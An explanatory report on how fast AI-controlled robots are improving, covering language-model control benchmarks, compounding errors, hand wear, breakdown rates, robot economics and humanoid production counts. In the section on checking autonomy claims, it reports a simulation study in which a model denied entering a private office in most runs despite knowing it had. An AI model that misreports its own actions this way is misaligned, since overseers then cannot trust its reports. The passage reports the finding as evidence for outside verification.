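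The results by task resemble the findings of Epoch AI's audit. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. Astra also never failed at playing a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus or fitting a part onto a moving cart. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher in 90 episodes, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

Real robots are harder to control. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from an evaluation company, ranks language models first and second in the company's index of robot control, ahead of every model built specially for robots. Yet on a leading test with real robots, the best language model finished only one in ten of the hardest tasks. Another new test, Robots' Last Exam, uses ten scenarios from real jobs, such as making milk tea and working a till. Fable 5.2 and Astra both scored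 zero on its manipulation component, according to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026).

Test results conflict on whether language models now handle objects better than specialised models. In a simulation that 新智元 covered in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, four slightly older language models understood instructions and space better than specialised models, but one specialised model beat all four at tasks like opening doors and pouring. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cites two newer papers in which Astra beat the best specialised vision-language-action models at manipulation. Newer models and different tasks could explain the conflict.

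Anthropic found that language models manipulate objects much better when they supervise a VLA than when they move the robot directly. The combination did worse overall than the VLA alone because the language model sometimes overrode good movements. However, the strongest language models helped with tasks the VLA couldn't do alone. Language models are also slow. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on connecting them to robots, lists the long delay between commands as one of the main remaining limits.

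Binder claims that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. Playground's results fit this view, since the language models that were better at programming were usually better at controlling robots. Across 21 models, the rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. But Astra and Fable 5.2 controlled robots much better than their programming scores predicted, and Playground suggests that their developers may have trained them specifically for robots. If so, some of the recent jump came from deliberate work on robotics, and the next improvement in office work may not bring another.

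### Extrapolating the recent gains

Playground measures progress by the odds that the best model will outscore π0, the leading model of October 2024. Those odds doubled about every five months for two years, but since September they have doubled about every five weeks. The faster trend rests on very little data. The odds rose about ninefold in three months, but just two models, Fable 5.2 and Astra, account for a fivefold rise within eight days.

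Playground calculates that within a year, the best model would finish about nine in ten of the hardest tasks on the real-robot test if progress follows the fast trend, but only about a quarter if it follows the slow one.

Costs would also fall, because most of the money is spent on failed attempts. Each completed task now takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. One attempt in ten succeeds, so each attempt takes about three minutes and $11.50. A robot that nearly always succeeded would therefore need about three minutes and $12 per task. That is still more than $200 an hour, so language models would also have to become much cheaper to run before they could compete with most workers.

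Past predictions about robots have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. Bhamidipaty and colleagues collected decades of forecasts, including one from 1983, that household robots were about ten years away. The designer of the Robot Olympics, by contrast, "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do. The errors differ partly because the predictions were about different things. Robots can now do many things once on video, as the Olympics required, but the old forecasts were about machines that people would buy and rely on.

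### Checking a claim of autonomy

A reader who sees a robot doing something impressive can ask five questions:

- Is the footage uncut and at normal speed? Figure's package demonstration ran for an hour without a cut, which is rare. Some videos of robots tidying bedrooms play at up to ten times normal speed.
- Had the robot seen these objects and this place before? In Physical Intelligence's key demonstration, the robot turned the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had practised on that lock.
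- How many trials were there, and did the company report all of them? Ten successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate of only 74%. Showing 99% reliability with reasonable confidence takes about 300 successes without a failure.
- How often did a person step in? If a robot needs help twice an hour for three minutes each time, one person can look after ten robots at most. If it needs help once every ten hours, the limit rises to 200.
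- Could anyone have been controlling it remotely? Video can't settle this, so the company should say explicitly that no one was, for the whole run. Loki Robotics ran cleaning robots in eight-hour shifts for more than six months, but said that many unusual situations required teleoperation.

It also matters who judges whether the robot succeeded. In simulations designed to provoke failures, Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had, so a robot's own report is poor evidence. Independent tests have problems too. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams that volunteered to compare pairs of models for RoboArena, a shared ranking, often left evaluations unfinished.

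### Compounding errors and recovery

A high success rate on single actions can still mean frequent failure on whole jobs. Suppose that clearing a table and loading a dishwasher takes 50 steps, and a robot succeeds at each step 99% of the time. If one failure ruins the job and the failures are independent, the chance of finishing is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$$

or about 61%. To finish 90% of jobs, the robot would need to succeed at about 99.8% of steps.

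In practice, failures are rarely independent. If the robot succeeded at every step in half of all kitchens and at 98% of steps in the rest, its average per step would still be 99%, but it would finish about 68% of jobs instead of 61%. In the difficult kitchens it would finish only 36%, and the owners would probably return it.

Recovery changes the result much more. Let *p* be the chance that a step succeeds the first time, and *c* the chance that the robot notices a failure and puts it right. The chance of getting through the step is then

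$$p + (1-p)c.$$

With *p* at 99% and *c* at 90%, this comes to 99.9% per step, and the robot finishes 95% of its jobs. A robot that succeeds at only 95% of steps would finish 8% of its jobs without recovery, but 78% if it could correct 90% of its mistakes. That is more than the 61% the first robot would finish without recovery.

Imitation alone is a poor way to learn how to recover from mistakes. If every demonstration goes smoothly, none of them shows what to do with a cup that has tipped over. A small error puts the robot in a situation unlike those in its training, where its next prediction is likely to be worse. Developers can deliberately record people correcting mistakes, or let the robot practise through reinforcement learning.

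A robot also needs a record of its recent actions to recover from mistakes. In the simulation 新智元 reported, Astra put blocks into a box in all four layouts with its full control system, but in only two when the researchers removed the record of its earlier actions. In both failures, it picked up the block but kept repeating the same unsuccessful attempt to place it. When the researchers instead removed feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, the success rate for following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average time rose from about 33 minutes to 58.

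Robots can't undo some mistakes. A robot can pick up a towel it dropped, but it can't restore a smashed glass or an overcooked steak, which is one reason robots have progressed further with laundry than with cooking.

Compounding also makes steady progress look sudden. As success per step rises from 95% to 99% and then to 99.9%, the share of 50-step jobs that a robot finishes without having to correct a mistake goes from 8% to 61% to 95%. Someone who counted only finished jobs would see almost no improvement for years, and then a rapid change. Success per step and the share of mistakes corrected are better early signs of progress, but companies rarely publish either.

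## Checking whether robot bodies last and pay for themselves

Good control doesn't guarantee the third condition, that a robot earns more than it costs. A robot that sorted parcels perfectly would still lose money if its hands wore out so quickly that replacing them cost more than the work earned.

### Bad bodies or bad brains

Manufacturers already build humanoid robots by the thousand, but few of them do much useful work. Cotra and Lee debated whether "bad bodies" or "bad brains" are the main reason. Cotra leans towards brains, and thinks they were also the main problem for self-driving cars. Lee thinks robot hands are far cruder than human ones, and also worries about energy use, reliability and repairs. Lee imagines a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two per charge and needs repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heal minor injuries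 by itself.

Having a person steer the robot can help show whether the body or the AI is causing a failure. If a skilled operator can do the job through the same arms and hands, the body is good enough and the AI is at fault. Operators have folded shirts, laced shoes and turned keys this way to produce training data, so today's bodies can already do these tasks. But if the operator fails, the control equipment may be to blame. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026), a survey of robot hands, describes a study in which a camera-based control system never succeeded at wiping a whiteboard or typing. In the same study, one system produced 17 times as many successful demonstrations as another.

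A trial in November gives Cotra some support. In *Automation exception logs (robotics)*, Neely (2026) reports that six humanoids from the Chinese company AgiBot started a 24-hour shift in a Shanghai convenience store and four finished it. One of the others failed because of its AI: it met a full rubbish bin, couldn't get around it and walked out of the shop. But a day is too short for many parts to wear out, so the trial provides little evidence about Lee's concerns.

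### Whether dexterity needs touch

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner, makes a more specific argument about hands. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to take over existing manual jobs at any time within decades.

Robotics companies hope that dexterity will come from large amounts of data, as speech recognition, image labelling and language did. Brooks replies that in all three cases engineers first put the data into a form that was known to keep what mattered. Speech recognition systems, for example, start with processing that telephone companies had already developed to keep the parts of a voice signal that listeners need. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record, transmit and replay touch. A video of someone opening a jar shows where the fingers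 go but not how hard they press.

To show how much touch matters, Brooks describes a laboratory film of a woman who takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles and drops matches, and takes about four times as long. A reader objected that she had learned the task with touch and then lost it, whereas an algorithm could learn from the start with other sensors. Brooks answered that his essay criticised training from ordinary cameras alone, which Tesla and Figure had announced. This claim is much narrower than the essay's title suggests.

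Later evidence on whether robots need touch is mixed. Physical Intelligence's success with the key and the peanut butter shows that some tasks that seem to need touch don't. Robots may also need far fewer touch sensors than a human hand has. In an experiment Pei cites, a robot hand kept 93% of its performance after researchers cut its touch sensors from 92 to 21. In another study, though, adding touch sensors to the fingertips raised success by an average of 25%. In a third, 10,000 hours of recordings from gloves trained a robot better than 2 million hours of web video. Gloves also track finger positions more accurately than video, so touch may not explain the whole difference. Companies have started to collect better data, and one has recorded about ten million glove episodes in homes, according to press reports that Pei cites.

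Binder avoids the problem by arguing that most production doesn't need dexterity. If amputees can farm and weld with split hooks, robots with simple grippers should be able to do many jobs too, especially once engineers redesign work that was planned around human hands. Brooks disputes the claim that humanoids could do existing jobs without such redesign, so the two disagree less than it seems. He expects plenty of "humanoids" within fifteen years, many of them with wheels, two-fingered grippers or suction cups. If the forecast allows robots of any shape, poor touch will delay jobs like finding keys in a bag or washing a patient much more than it delays loading a machine.

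### How long hands last

A dexterous robot hand packs many small moving parts into the same space as a split hook, which has little that can break. According to droids in *the forearm is the new hand inside*, Elon Musk has estimated that the hand is about 60% of the challenge of building Tesla's Optimus humanoid.

Robot hands come in three main designs. Linkage hands push the fingers with rigid rods, tendon hands pull them with cords, and direct-drive hands have a small motor at each joint. Linkage hands are cheap and tough, but most have only about six independent movements, while the best of the others have 20 or more.

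An industry insider quoted in 时代财经's *单只成本超6000美元，只能用6周！马斯克也解不开的机器人灵巧手到底难在哪？* (2026) said the average life of linkage hands had risen within a year from half a month to two or three months. Few makers of more dexterous designs would promise more than one month. The article also relays a report that Tesla's hands cost over $6,000 each and lasted six weeks when sorting parcels. Replacement parts came to nearly $100,000 a year per robot, about what replacing both hands every six weeks would cost.

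*十几万元的灵巧手寿命最多几个月 业界如何打破不耐用“魔咒”？* (杨, 2026) reports a similar range from the chairman of a robot-hand maker, who said that dexterous hands costing upwards of 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) last from a few weeks to three months in continuous industrial work. His company was about to launch a hand whose tendons can be replaced in three minutes, so he had a reason to stress the problem.

A robot hand's lifespan is more informative in grips than in weeks. In *人形机器人的寿命短板* (彭, 2026), a manager at the warehouse robotics company Geek+ says that a warehouse robot grips something 8,000 to 10,000 times a day, while leading hands last 300,000 to 500,000 cycles. At that rate, a hand would last one to two months. Lifespan also depends on load. Another company said some of its hands, made by the market leader Inspire, broke after lifting 5 kg about 50 times. Inspire called this an isolated case and said its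 hands had survived up to a million cycles under load in its own tests. Pei warns that such figures can't be compared unless the tests use the same loads and the same definition of failure.

Laboratory tests are usually much easier on the hand. The hand in *Aero Hand Open* (2026), an open-source design with $314 worth of parts, survived more than 400,000 cycles over about 90 hours, but it was only opening and closing. *ORCA* (2025) stopped its test after 2,250 grips, which it considered sufficient, but a warehouse robot would do that many in about a quarter of a day.

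The cost of wear is easiest to judge per grip. One new hand with 22 independent movements reportedly costs $6,500. If it lasts 300,000 grips, each grip costs 2.2 cents. A $930 linkage hand with the same life costs 0.3 cents per grip. A worker who costs $30 an hour and makes 450 grips an hour costs 6.7 cents per grip. The $6,500 hand would therefore use up a third of the saving in wages, before counting the cost of the rest of the robot. If it lasted a million grips, the lifetime Pei thinks industry will require, it would use up a tenth.

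### How often the whole robot breaks down

Figure has published one of the longest records of a humanoid at work. *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that Figure's robots ran for more than 1,250 hours at a car plant, loading sheet metal in ten-hour shifts. Figure says there were "minimal hardware failures" but gives no number. The forearm failed most often, partly because its tightly packed parts were hard to cool. Figure had aimed for zero human interventions per shift but, according to Assembly Magazine, shared no data on how well the robots met its targets.

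Engineers measure reliability by the mean time between failures, which is the total hours worked divided by the number of breakdowns. 程 (2026) reports in *小螺号｜2000小时无故障写进硬指标，机器人要先“用得住”* that Beijing's city government wants humanoids to exceed 2,000 hours by 2028. A robot that met this target and worked 20 hours a day would break down every 100 days on average, so a company with 1,000 of them would average ten breakdowns a day.

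Proving that a robot is this reliable takes a lot of testing. If breakdowns happen at a constant rate, the chance of running for *t* hours without one is

$$P(\text{no failure}) = e^{-t/M}$$

where *M* is the mean time between failures. To be 95% confident that *M* is at least 2,000 hours, a company would need about 6,000 robot-hours without a breakdown. Even a perfect record over Figure's 1,250 hours would have shown only that *M* was above about 400.

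More recent demonstrations are shorter. In October, Figure's newer model walked on a treadmill for nine days (Le Fil Robotique, *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas lors d'un test d'endurance*, 2026). It took 1.2 million steps, about as many as the older robots took in the whole BMW deployment. This is impressive for the legs, but the robot wasn't carrying anything and drew its power from a cable. Xiaomi's humanoids completed an eight-hour shift sorting parts at its car factory (Maxam, *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory*, 2026). Neely adds that there were two robots and no reported malfunctions, but that Xiaomi declined to say how many parts they sorted. Even if neither robot malfunctioned, sixteen robot-hours are too few to rule out an average of one breakdown every six hours.

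Robots can also lose working time without breaking. O’Shei (2026), in *Measuring robot fleets by autonomous hours over shipments*, notes that the hours a robot is switched on include resets, help from operators and pauses to let hot joints cool. AgiBot has started cooling its robots' joints with liquid. AgiBot has also proposed measuring a fleet by multiplying the number of active robots by their autonomous hours and by their output relative to a person. By this measure, 100 robots that each work ten hours a day at a fifth of human speed provide 200 human hours of work a day.

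### Batteries and falls

McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* reports that most humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge, while shifts last eight to twelve. Beijing's target for 2028 is only four hours of continuous work. A robot that worked for two hours and then charged for one could work at most 16 hours a day. Swapping the battery takes minutes, so a robot can still work a full shift, but the employer has to buy spare batteries and have a person or machine change them. A robot arm bolted to the floor doesn't need a battery because it can be plugged in.

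Two-legged robots can also fall. Brooks explains that most of them balance by using powerful motors to push energy into the legs, and in a fall that energy can swing a metal limb into a bystander. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions weighs eight times as much, and Brooks calculates that its movements take eight times the energy. The energy of toppling over grows 16-fold, because the heavier body also falls twice as far. Brooks therefore advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot.

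This argument is based on physics and includes no count of how often robots fall. Someone at Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, replied under the essay that factories can keep robots in areas without people. Wheels would also solve most of the problem. Falls matter most in homes and hospitals, where robots have to work within reach of people.

### The cost of an hour's work

The cost of running a robot for an hour can be written as

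$$\text{cost per hour} = \frac{P/L + mP}{H} + e + c + s$$

where *P* is the robot's price, *L* is its life in years, *m* is the share of its price that the owner spends on maintenance each year, and *H* is the hours it works per year. The other terms are the hourly costs of electricity (*e*), computing (*c*) and supervision (*s*).

Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, assumes a $10,000 robot that works around the clock for three years, so the hardware costs about $0.40 an hour. Annual maintenance at 33% of the purchase price adds nearly as much, and electricity adds $0.03. The total is about $0.80 an hour, excluding computing.

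Computing could cost far more than all of that at first. Todd allows up to $10 an hour, based on the price of a long-outdated model, and expects the cost to fall threefold each year, to about a cent after six years. The language models that lead Playground's rankings cost more than $200 an hour. A smaller model running on the robot's own computer would be much cheaper.

Todd leaves out supervision and assumes that the robot never stops. The estimate is also for an hour of the robot's time, so a robot that takes five times as long as a person would cost $4 instead of $0.80 to do what a person does in an hour. That is still cheap compared with wages in rich countries, so if robots ever become as cheap and durable as Todd assumes, they won't have to work as fast as people.

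### Redoing Binder's payback calculation

Binder considers a robot that costs $30,000 and replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour. At human speed, the robot pays for itself after 1,000 hours of work, which takes six weeks if it works around the clock, or 25 weeks if it replaces only one 40-hour-a-week job.

Many robots are much slower than people. A robot working 20 hours a day at a fifth of human speed would do the equivalent of four hours of human work, worth $120, and would take 250 days to earn back its price. Each row of the table below adds one more assumption. The repair rate is Todd's, and the supervision and computing costs are invented.

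| Assumption added | Left over per day | Days to repay $30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Human speed, 24 hours a day | $720 | 42 |
| A fifth of human speed, 20 hours a day | $120 | 250 |
| Repairs at 33% of the price per year | $93 | 323 |
| One supervisor at $30 an hour for every 20 robots | $63 | 477 |
| Computing at $1 an hour, plus electricity | $42 | 710 |

The payback time has gone from six weeks to almost two years, so how long the robot lasts now matters. The owner makes about $16,000 if it lasts three years but loses about $7,000 if it lasts 18 months.

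Changes to the other assumptions matter just as much. With one supervisor for every ten robots, payback would take more than six years. Doubling the robot's speed would shorten the payback time from 710 days to 185, whereas halving its price would shorten it only to 269. If workers and supervisors cost $10 an hour, the robot would lose money every day.

Repairs could easily cost more than Todd assumes. The reported parts bill for Tesla's robots is about $270 a day, more than twice what the slow robot earns. A robot that worked around the clock at human speed could earn enough to cover it. How durable a robot has to be therefore depends on how well the AI controls it, so looking at the body alone can't settle the dispute between Cotra and Lee.

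Lee cites Starship's delivery robot, a box on wheels that carries lunches along pavements, as an example of a robot with good enough hardware but poor economics. It already worked well when Lee reported on it six years before the debate, and it seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since, but its robots are still far from common. Lee suspects that maintenance and thin profit margins are part of the reason.

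### Current prices and the experience curve

McKinsey estimates that typical humanoid prototypes cost $150,000 to $500,000, and thinks the cost must fall to between $20,000 and $50,000 before humanoids can compete with human labour in most industries. Repairs to a $150,000 robot would cost $136 a day at Todd's rate, more than the slow robot in the table earns. 彭 says Chinese companies generally charge several hundred thousand yuan, or about $40,000 and up.

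Some humanoids are already much cheaper. Unitree sells its child-sized G1 for about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for Optimus. But McKinsey says Unitree's cheapest models can carry almost nothing and suit research and demonstrations better than industrial work. Price comparisons are useful to a forecaster only among robots that can do the same job.

Todd expects costs to fall along an experience curve. If each doubling of production cuts the cost by a fraction *r*, the cost after *n* doublings is

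$$C_n = C_0(1-r)^n$$

where *C*₀ is the starting cost. Todd starts with a $100,000 robot and an industry that makes 10,000 a year. With *r* at 20%, as for solar panels, ten doublings reduce the cost to 10.7% of its starting value, or about $10,700. Production would by then be about 10 million a year. (Strictly, the curve depends on cumulative production, but that rises by roughly the same factor when growth is steady.)

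The result is very sensitive to *r*. Todd mentions estimates of *r* from other industries that range from 5% to 40%. After ten doublings, the same robot would cost about $60,000 if *r* is 5% and $600 if *r* is 40%.

Brooks doubts that anything close to a tenfold fall is possible. In remarks quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), he argues that machines that lift loads can't shrink the way computer chips did. Today's machines may be about four times as large as they need to be, which would allow at most a fourfold fall in price. That limit seems too strict for hands, because companies still assemble most of them manually in small numbers, and mass production could make them cheaper without making them smaller. But the comparison with solar panels is optimistic for a machine full of precision gears. Even a fourfold fall would bring Todd's robot down to $25,000, within McKinsey's range. The disagreement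 matters more for household robots, which would probably have to be cheaper.

Falling prices don't necessarily mean falling costs. Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 2*, reports that humanoid makers are cutting prices while much of the industry loses money. Competition among Chinese suppliers is also making robot hands cheaper, but Wang (2026), in *Robot hands get cheaper, but factories still want proof*, finds that manufacturers have not yet proved that the hands work reliably in industry at a competitive cost.

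### Competition from simpler machines

Binder's calculation compares a robot with a worker, but many employers could also buy a simpler machine. Lee argues that for most tasks, a cheaper and more durable robot can already do 90% of the work if someone puts the box of parts next to it.

A humanoid is worth much less if a fixed arm can do most of the same job. Suppose an arm does 90% of a job that costs $30 an hour in human labor, leaving $3 an hour of human work. A humanoid that could do the whole job would save only $3 an hour more than the arm. If it cost $20,000 more than the arm, it would need about 6,700 hours to repay the difference, or nine months of working around the clock at human speed.

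In Instrumental's *How Much Complexity Do Humanoid Hands Need for Manufacturing?*, Agility says customers care more about durability and how much the robot can carry than about human-like hands. Agility fits its Digit robot with simple interchangeable grippers. The Geek+ manager says two-fingered grippers have essentially no durability problem but can't handle the million or so different products in a large warehouse. His company chose three fingers as a compromise, partly because they leave more room for sturdy motors and cables.

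More dexterous hands have some advantages. Xiaomi studied 1,827 factory procedures and found that hands with 17 to 21 independent movements gripped objects stably 15% to 38% more often than hands with 6 to 15. The gains tailed off above 23. But Xiaomi itself makes a hand with 21 independent movements. A review of 125 papers, which Pei also cites, concluded that a human-like design doesn't help a hand manipulate objects within its grasp. Companies are still adding joints. 1X's new hand for its household robot Neo has 25, according to Dezeen's *1X Technologies designs humanoid hand to "match or surpass human capability"*.

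### Thresholds to watch

The thresholds below are for a robot that costs about $30,000 and does industrial work in a rich country. They would be lower for a faster robot and higher for a slower one.

| Measure | Recent evidence | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hand life | 300,000 to 500,000 cycles for leading products | A million grips under realistic loads |
| Time between failures | 1,250 hours at BMW, with an unstated number of failures | 2,000 hours, shown by 6,000 robot-hours without a failure |
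| Battery | Two to four hours per charge | A full shift, including charging or swaps |
| Service life | Beijing's target is over five years by 2028 | At least two years of near-continuous work, and preferably three |
| Supervision | Companies rarely publish it | At least 20 robots per person |
| Price | $150,000 to $500,000 for typical prototypes | $20,000 to $50,000 for a robot that can carry useful loads |

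A robot has to pass these tests together. Otherwise, a company could reach a million grips by lifting only light objects such as socks, or sell a $15,000 robot that needs constant supervision. The best evidence would be a customer's own records of output, repairs and staff time over a year or more.

Cotra would like to see a graph of how fast robot hands are improving, and wonders whether anyone could build a great one for $100 million. If so, the obstacle would be cost, which an experience curve might bring down, rather than engineering knowledge. Lee would watch costs and repairs, and accepts that cheap, reliable humanoids with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people had fitted machines with bigger knobs. Lee would take a rapid rise in the number of such humanoids as a sign of having been wrong.

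## Estimating how fast robot production could grow

Even a robot that earns more than it costs will be rare until companies have the factories and parts to make it in large numbers. A million robots a year might meet demand from warehouses in several countries, but taking over most physical work would require well over a hundred million machines.

### Production in 2025

Denain and Rivière estimate how many robots of each type companies made in 2025, and how quickly annual production had been doubling since 2022.

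| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of annual production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

They trust the quadruped trend more than the humanoid one, because customers already use quadrupeds for inspection, security and surveillance. But their quadruped count may be too high. They give the Chinese company Unitree about 40% of the market, which would be 32,000 robots in 2025. Unitree's prospectus reports sales of 33,294 quadrupeds from 2023 through 2025, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). Unless Unitree sold almost all of these in 2025, either the quadruped count or the market share is wrong.

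The slow growth trend for robot arms may be out of date. Xinhua's *前三季度我国工业机器人产量同比增长29.1%* (2026) reports that China's output of industrial robots was 29.1% higher in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same period a year earlier. At that rate, output would double in under three years.

### Why humanoid counts disagree

Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in 2025 ranged from 13,000, by the research firm Omdia (Ngo, 2026, *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*), to 18,000, by IDC (CGTN, 2026, *IDC report*).

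Estimates for the first half of 2026 vary more widely. Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 humanoid robots worldwide, Counterpoint counted over 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance counted over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone (ChinaTechNews, 2026). *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that IDC counted nearly 25,000. The highest figure, more than 40,000 for China alone, comes from another Chinese industry body, quoted in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026).

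The three research firms also give figures for the two largest makers, AgiBot and Unitree. Smart Analytics Global's figures appear in TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026).

| Research firm | AgiBot | Unitree | All other makers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 8,400 | 5,900 | 4,800 | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint | 9,700 | 7,000 | 5,300 | 22,000 |
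| IDC | 8,600 | 5,000 | 11,400 | 25,000 |

The firms disagree most about the smaller makers. If Counterpoint is right about AgiBot and Unitree, the other makers would have had to ship more than 23,000 robots for the total to reach 40,000.

Differing definitions of "humanoid" could explain part of this. Some robots have a humanoid upper body on a wheeled base. Unitree leaves its wheeled two-armed robots out of its humanoid figures, but Counterpoint Research ranks Galbot, which makes one, third among humanoid makers.

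Some counts may also cover robots made rather than delivered. Unitree says it made over 6,500 humanoids in 2025 but delivered about 5,500. Tao and Zhang describe the 40,000 as shipments, but Adamas Intelligence's *China humanoid robot output to top 100,000 units in 2026* gives the same number as output. An output figure can include unsold stock, prototypes and robots that makers keep for their own use. According to Global Times (2026), Morgan Stanley's forecast of 446,000 shipments a year in China by 2030 excludes prototypes, robots kept for makers' own use and robots made for pre-order trials.

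Unitree's recent output suggests that this difference is large. By mid-August 2026 it had made about 18,000 two-legged humanoids in total, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026). It must have made about 11,000 of those in 2026. If production was steady, Unitree made almost 9,000 in the first half of the year, more than any of the three firms says it shipped. The 40,000 is therefore probably a count of output under a broad definition.

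The counts agree much more closely on growth. Compared with the first half of 2025, shipments rose about 3.7-fold according to Smart Analytics Global, almost fourfold according to Counterpoint and 5.3-fold according to IDC. At these rates, shipments double every five to just over six months. A forecast that starts from a count wrong by a factor of two will therefore be off by about six months at the current pace.

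Growth may already be slowing. Eastmoney reports that Counterpoint put the third-quarter total at just over 16,000 humanoids, compared with an average of 11,000 a quarter in the first half. This increase implies a doubling time of about eight months.

### Who buys them

Chinese customers bought about 78% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, according to IDC data reported by Koetsier. About 69% of all shipments went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres, down from 83.8% a year earlier. Counterpoint Research similarly puts the share for comparable uses at over 60%, and says another 19% of humanoids went to service and guidance, such as in unstaffed pharmacies. It also says AgiBot's small X2 is popular with companies that rent out robots for performances.

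Smart Analytics Global found that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*, whereas Counterpoint's categories for manufacturing and warehouses add up to only 18%. The two firms may be describing the same sales, because a robot rented out to dance at a shopping centre is in commercial use.

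This matters for extrapolation because demand for performing robots is limited. *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* (Li, 2026) concludes that mass production in China has outrun proven demand. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, cites an assessment that humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people. If factories don't start buying in quantity before entertainers and laboratories have enough robots, production could stop growing for a while, even with a working supply chain.

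### The largest makers

AgiBot had made 20,000 humanoids by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). AgiBot and Unitree are far ahead of their American rivals. Tesla and Figure each shipped a few hundred humanoids or fewer in 2025, according to Omdia figures in Fortune (2026).

Tesla has since expanded production quickly. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* that by September Tesla was making several hundred Optimus robots a week, but its suppliers could not keep up. Even 300 a week would be about 16,000 a year, as many as the whole industry made in 2025. In October Tesla described its new production lines in Fremont, California, as an "Early Ramp" and gave no output target, according to *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target*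 (EconoTimes, 2026).

Tesla's Optimus production lines have a planned capacity of a million robots a year, and Elon Musk expects large-scale production around the end of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla's Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026). A million a year is more than 19,000 a week, or about 64 times a rate of 300 a week. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that customers will have to wait until late 2027 for their first deliveries, and that Musk blamed the delay on the hands, durability and AI. Tesla could therefore have the capacity to make a million robots a year before it has a robot good enough to sell.

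### Extending the trend

The simplest way to forecast production is to assume that it keeps doubling at its current pace. Denain and Rivière extend each trend to 2031 and estimate that there would be about 75 million humanoids and 24 million quadrupeds in the world. They consider the humanoid figure much more speculative. Increasing production from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is easier than increasing it from 500,000 to a million, and most of today's buyers don't need the robots to do useful work.

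Market researchers also expect humanoid growth to slow. Smart Analytics Global forecasts almost 60,000 shipments in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030, which implies a doubling time of about 16 months. IDC now expects more than 750,000 a year by 2030, up from 510,000 in its April forecast (IDC, 2026). Xinhua's *China's output of humanoid robot to exceed 100,000 this year* (2026) quotes a Chinese ministry official's higher forecast for 2026, of more than 100,000 humanoids, which would require making about 60,000 in the second half of the year.

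None of these forecasts shows what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. Demand would then be almost unlimited, and production would depend on how fast industry could expand.

### Wartime production as a guide

To estimate that speed, Denain and Rivière looked at industries that had to expand suddenly, mostly because of war. For each, they compared the factor by which production grew per year before and after the shock. The last column below shows the second factor divided by the first.

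| Case | Before | After | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

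Denain and Rivière conclude that shocks accelerate growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. That range excludes rubber, which started from almost nothing and still took four years to become an industry. It also excludes drones, although they are the only robots in the table. Ukrainian workshops showed that drone production can start without purpose-built factories, but world drone production accelerated less than production in any other case.

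If production grew by a factor *g* per year before the shock, and the shock multiplies that by *k*, the new doubling time in months is

$$T = \frac{12 \ln 2}{\ln(kg)}.$$

Production of quadruped robots doubles every ten months, so its annual growth factor, *g*, is about 2.3. Multiplying *g* by an acceleration factor of 1.4 raises it to 3.2 and shortens the doubling time to seven months. An acceleration factor of 2.2 shortens the doubling time to five months.

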